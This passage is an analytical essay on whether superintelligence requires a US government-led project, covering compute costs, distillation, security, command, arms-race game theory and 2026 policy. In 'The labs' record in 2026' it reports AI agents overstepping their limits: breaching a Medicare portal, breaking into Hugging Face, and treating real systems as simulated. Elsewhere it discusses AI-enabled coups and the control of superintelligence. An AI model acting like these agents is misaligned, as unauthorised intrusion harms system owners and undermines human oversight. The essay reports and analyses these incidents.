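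One reason is that followers can copy. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) reported in November that Chinese developers were increasingly doing this. Secrecy doesn't seem to last long either. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. This weakens the second reason in Aschenbrenner's footnote, the secret algorithms. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it doesn't let a developer take the lead.

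### The frontier moves too

By the time a result that first cost $1 billion can be reproduced for $10 million, the leaders will have more capable systems. On Aschenbrenner's figures, better algorithms account for only half of the frontier's growth, measured in orders of magnitude. A team that never adds chips therefore advances half as fast as the frontier and falls another six months behind every year.

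The leading companies are adding chips. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Lee (2025) expected a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

Chinese labs have stayed only months behind US labs partly because they have grown too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as any earlier open-weight model (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Training a model that size takes a large cluster, and much of the computing was done abroad, where Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips that the US didn't let them import.

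In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. The new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American labs are also clamping down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* calls Chinese developers' prospects dire.

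Moonshot has an interest in how officials see the rule, and its estimate is a forecast made within days of the rule taking effect. Still, the estimate is good evidence that the best open-weight models come from companies with large clusters, not small teams with clever algorithms. If the rule works, those who adapt Chinese models will have less to adapt. That would be because of a government's decision about chips, not because nobody in China could afford them.

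A lag matters more if AI research speeds up. *Situational Awareness* calls a lead of months in superintelligence "potentially decisive in military conflict". At the ordinary pace of research, a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.5 in algorithmic efficiency. If automated researchers make a decade's progress in a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, the same lead amounts to a factor of about 46.

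Followers would presumably automate their research as well, four months later. But they would have less compute for experiments, and a leader that kept its best model in-house would leave them nothing to distil. If automation speeds research up tenfold, a lag that hardly matters to a business choosing a chatbot could therefore matter enormously to a country. METR's estimate of the speedup for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times, which would make the four-month lead worth a factor of about two.

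### One machine, many owners

Ownership of a large cluster could still be spread across the whole country, even if the engineering requires the hardware to be concentrated. A trillion dollars is about $2,900 per US resident, and $100 billion is about $290.

Members would pay more than the price per person suggests, because the chips would need replacing and not everyone would join. Spending $2,900 each every five years comes to $580 a year per person, or $2,320 for a family of four. If only a tenth of residents joined, each would owe $29,000 for the trillion-dollar cluster or $2,900 for the smaller one. People who expected to use the results anyway would have little reason to contribute, unless the cooperative reserved its models for members. A government could solve this by taxing everyone, but then the citizens' cluster would be hard to tell from a state one.

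Owning a share also gives people little control by itself. Millions of Americans own a small part of the largest clusters through pension funds that hold Microsoft or Alphabet shares, but they have almost no say in what those clusters train.

Pluralis-8B is a small test of whether a cooperative would do better. The company Pluralis, which built it, wants models to be "collectively trained, collectively owned". Each participant holds only one section of the model, so nobody can take the whole model, and its value should stay with the people who contributed machines.

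Control is much less spread out. Avraham and colleagues describe a single component, called the Authorizer, that controls which machines may join and assigns each one a section of the model. Pluralis also hosts the services that monitor the run and save copies of its progress. Somebody has to keep out saboteurs and restart a run that fails, but whoever runs those services has far more power than someone who lends a graphics card. A cooperative with a $100 billion cluster would need operators too, and its members would need a way to choose them, overrule them and decide what the model is for.

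Contributors to a pooled project can at least leave. The team that built Covenant-72B quit the network it had used, calling its decentralisation "theatre", according to *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) on the cryptocurrency blog BlockEden.xyz. The network carried on, and from June to August 2026 it hosted an open competition that produced a model with 10 billion parameters, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Leaving is easy when the project runs on 20 servers that belong to its members. If a cooperative built one enormous cluster, its members could sell their shares but couldn't take their part of the machine with them.

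## Do security, command and safety require a government-led project?

Someone has to command a trillion-dollar cluster, whoever owns it. Aschenbrenner's five reasons for choosing the US government, in Situational Awareness' *The Project*, come down to this:

- Superintelligence will be a weapon. He expects it to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and wants its first uses to be defences against superhuman hacking, drone swarms and engineered diseases.
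- Somebody accountable must command it. He doesn't want a chief executive or a non-profit's board to hold the equivalent of the nuclear button.
- China will try to steal it. He doubts that any company could stop Chinese intelligence without the vetting, monitoring and guarded sites that a government can provide.
- Safety decisions will come very fast. He imagines leaders wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests are unclear, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights.
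- The world will be dangerously unstable. He wants the US to lead an alliance of democracies, offer other countries a share of the benefits, and stop hostile states and terrorists from using superintelligence of their own.

These reasons don't depend on how much a superintelligence costs to train. If anyone could train one for $10 million, it would be just as dangerous a weapon and just as tempting to steal, but much harder for the government to control.

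### A weapon or a raw material?

Governments depend on many private technologies without taking over the industries behind them. The B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but the US government can leave both industries open because nobody can build the bomber without its blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees most of their supply chain.

AI could follow the usual pattern if a trained model is more like electricity than like a bomb. Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence supports this comparison. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems alone and 14–23% with Devin, a set of tools that let it work as an agent. If the tools matter that much, an army could buy the model from a company and keep its own tools secret.

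But a few engineers can copy tools like these in months, whereas few countries could make the chips or build a $100 billion cluster. A government that wants to keep AGI from its rivals would therefore guard the chips, the clusters and the weights, much as governments guard uranium enrichment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, also compares AI chips to uranium. The comparison with electricity has also weakened since 2024, because developers now train models to work as agents, and anyone who stole the weights would get much of that ability with them.

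The scale of the clusters makes state control feasible but not necessary. A state can control a bottleneck such as chips without running the project itself. In November 2026, the US government used its control over chips to restrict Chinese developers, and it didn't need to own an AI lab to do so.

Scale does not force the labs to merge either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

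### Keeping spies out

Aschenbrenner's strongest support on security comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, an AI and national security company, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre builders. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. They also describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but other defences are far more expensive. Some teams studying whether existing data centres could be made secure enough had tentatively concluded that they could not.

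Much of this evidence is anonymous or redacted, so outsiders can't check it. Harris and Harris also want less government control than Aschenbrenner does. Most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project from day to day. They recommend a partnership in which officials supervise the project and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

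Harris and Harris also treat cost as an argument for private funding rather than against it. They think the government would struggle to pay for the whole project, so they want private investors to keep funding the most expensive part, making AI more capable, in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors neglect because that work isn't profitable.

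Forethought questions whether security requires a single project. The government could protect several companies at once, or force them to protect themselves. One project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. A large enough project might even have more people and buildings to guard than the companies it replaced. Forethought's researchers admit that they aren't security experts, but their argument seems right on this point. The labs probably need the state's help against China, but they don't need to merge to get it.

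Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese spies would target AI companies, according to a *New Yorker* article that Varun quotes. There is less evidence that they regularly get the best models. Chinese developers have stayed months behind, which would be odd if their government could take the latest weights at will and shared them with developers. These developers have also learned a lot through distillation, which guards at a data centre can't prevent.

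### Who commands?

Aschenbrenner's case for government command is conservative. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but is restrained by laws, courts and habits that have lasted for centuries, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. The labs' special governance arrangements, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably meaning OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for public ownership from the left. He too calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, and he objects to leaving it with oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake.

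One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes weakens his case for a government-led project. He says a lab's chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Similarly, a president whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials wouldn't have to worry about anyone refusing an order. Courts and Congress would still exist, but they too rely on people to carry out their decisions.

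In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the AI itself would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. They doubt that anyone working quickly and in secret could figure out how to make it do so. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want overseers to talk directly to the project's researchers, and they want designers to decide in advance how many people must approve a major decision.

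Forethought weighs the risk of concentrated power against the dangers of racing, and tentatively concludes that merging the Western labs into one project would do more harm than good. Its researchers say they could easily be wrong. A merger would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety to beat a competitor, but it would also remove the rivals best able to expose misconduct, and the single project would have little reason to sell its best models to anyone. The project could promise to sell access and accept checks on its power, but those promises would restrain it less reliably than competition restrains companies.

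They suggest two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep competing, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Aschenbrenner makes a strong case against leaving superintelligence to an unsupervised chief executive, but he doesn't show that one project under the president would be safer than several companies under a regulator.

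### Would racing make anyone safer?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind such a race but argue that they count against it. If the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about survival, then China would have every reason to sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded.

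Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the US could avoid this danger and find a problem with each. If China did not realise what was at stake, the US would have no race to win. The US might keep its progress secret, but such a large project would be hard to hide. If China thought that it could win, the race would be close and the US would have no lead to use for safety work.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Then:

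- Holding back scores 10*p* on average.
- Racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the countries don't need much trust, and inspections could provide it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The result depends on the scores. If winning alone were worth more than 10, each country would want to race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision.

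Whether inspections would work is therefore crucial. Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and that chips with tamper-proof monitoring were years away. The US and Chinese governments have since begun to talk. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026), but he gave no details, and that agreement falls far short of letting inspectors into data centres.

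Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to deter bids for superintelligence that treaties can't prevent. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any country that makes such a bid can expect its rivals to disable the project. They might start with spying and hidden sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb the data centre. A Manhattan Project-style compound in the desert would be visible from space, and burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would raise the chances of a crisis over Taiwan becoming a war, even if no one attacked a data centre.

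Harris and Harris reply that a private company close to superintelligence would face the same sabotage. They are right, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this by describing the biggest companies' efforts as several "AI Manhattan Projects". The threat of attack is a reason not to rush, whether a government or a company leads the project.

Deterrence of this kind also requires rivals to know when to strike. Satellites can spot a cluster, but not the better algorithms that Aschenbrenner expects to produce the final jump to superintelligence. A cluster doing AI research would also look the same in satellite images as one serving customers. Rivals would therefore need spies inside the labs. The better Aschenbrenner's security worked, the less those spies could learn, which might make rivals more afraid.

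### The labs' record in 2026

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the labs had not shown the competence or seriousness that their own warnings called for. Several incidents in 2026 supported his criticism. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests while treating them as simulated, perhaps through motivated reasoning.

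The labs have also slowed down voluntarily, which Aschenbrenner thought competition might prevent. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes that the same essay proposed a five-part plan for AI legislation, so Amodei evidently doesn't think voluntary steps are enough.

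In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A longer delay would require the leading companies to act together, which is legally risky. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four of them, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the companies could discuss safety.

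This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs can't easily coordinate by themselves. But the government could help without running a lab, by granting the exemption or imposing the same delay on everyone. The break-ins show that the companies need supervision, but not that officials would have contained the agents better. Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident" that a government project would be competent.

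### Is Washington building The Project?

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). These names are therefore not evidence that building systems much smarter than humans requires a government-led project.

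The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. This is a long way from what Aschenbrenner described:

| Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026–28 | Position in 2026 |
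| --- | --- |
| The labs merge, more or less voluntarily | The labs remain rivals and have signed a voluntary accord |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | No such money by May |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | No coordinated coalition by May |
| Officials become frightened | The president called the danger a "hoax" in September, then said he didn't mind guardrails |
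| The intelligence agencies get heavily involved | The director of national intelligence leads the task force |

The entries for May come from Dubach, who found that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology had been much more accurate than his political ones. Dubach also noted that the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, to set up a government-led project. Earlier in the year, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned that he could invoke the act.

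In September, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) described US strategy as mostly "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, and he wrote this a week before the accord. But in November Trump still said he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

The government has become bolder where it sees a specific threat. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies found cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings but didn't announce a pause, which the government could have ordered under The Project.

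For now, Washington has a weaker alternative to The Project. It could still turn out to be an early stage of The Project, because Aschenbrenner allows until 2028 and expects a slow start. He recalls that the US set up a uranium committee in 1939 but began a full-scale effort to build the bomb only in December 1941. The same two-year delay, counted from the task force's announcement, would end in late 2028. The accord also resembles the labs' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which he took as a model for how the labs would join The Project.

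Aschenbrenner says The Project will happen "in one form or another", which makes it easy to mistake any government action for its beginning. A fair test would be whether the government or the companies decide what to train and who may use the results. If the companies still make those decisions at the end of 2028, his forecast will have failed, even if they have hired many auditors.

The Project seems less central to Aschenbrenner's thinking in his recent forecasts. Huxiu's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026) highlights four main points from his November letter to investors, none of them about the government taking control: faster AI research, the labs' revenue, the fund's investments and its losses.

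The letter's trillion-dollar revenue forecast is also in some tension with Aschenbrenner's earlier timetable. It relies partly on OpenAI and Anthropic selling AI to law and finance firms by the end of 2027, about when he had expected The Project to start and civilian uses to be postponed. Both forecasts can be right if The Project starts late or the government lets the companies keep selling. He has a large stake in the outcome, since Anthropic is his fund's biggest private investment and his wife, Avital Balwit, is Amodei's chief of staff.
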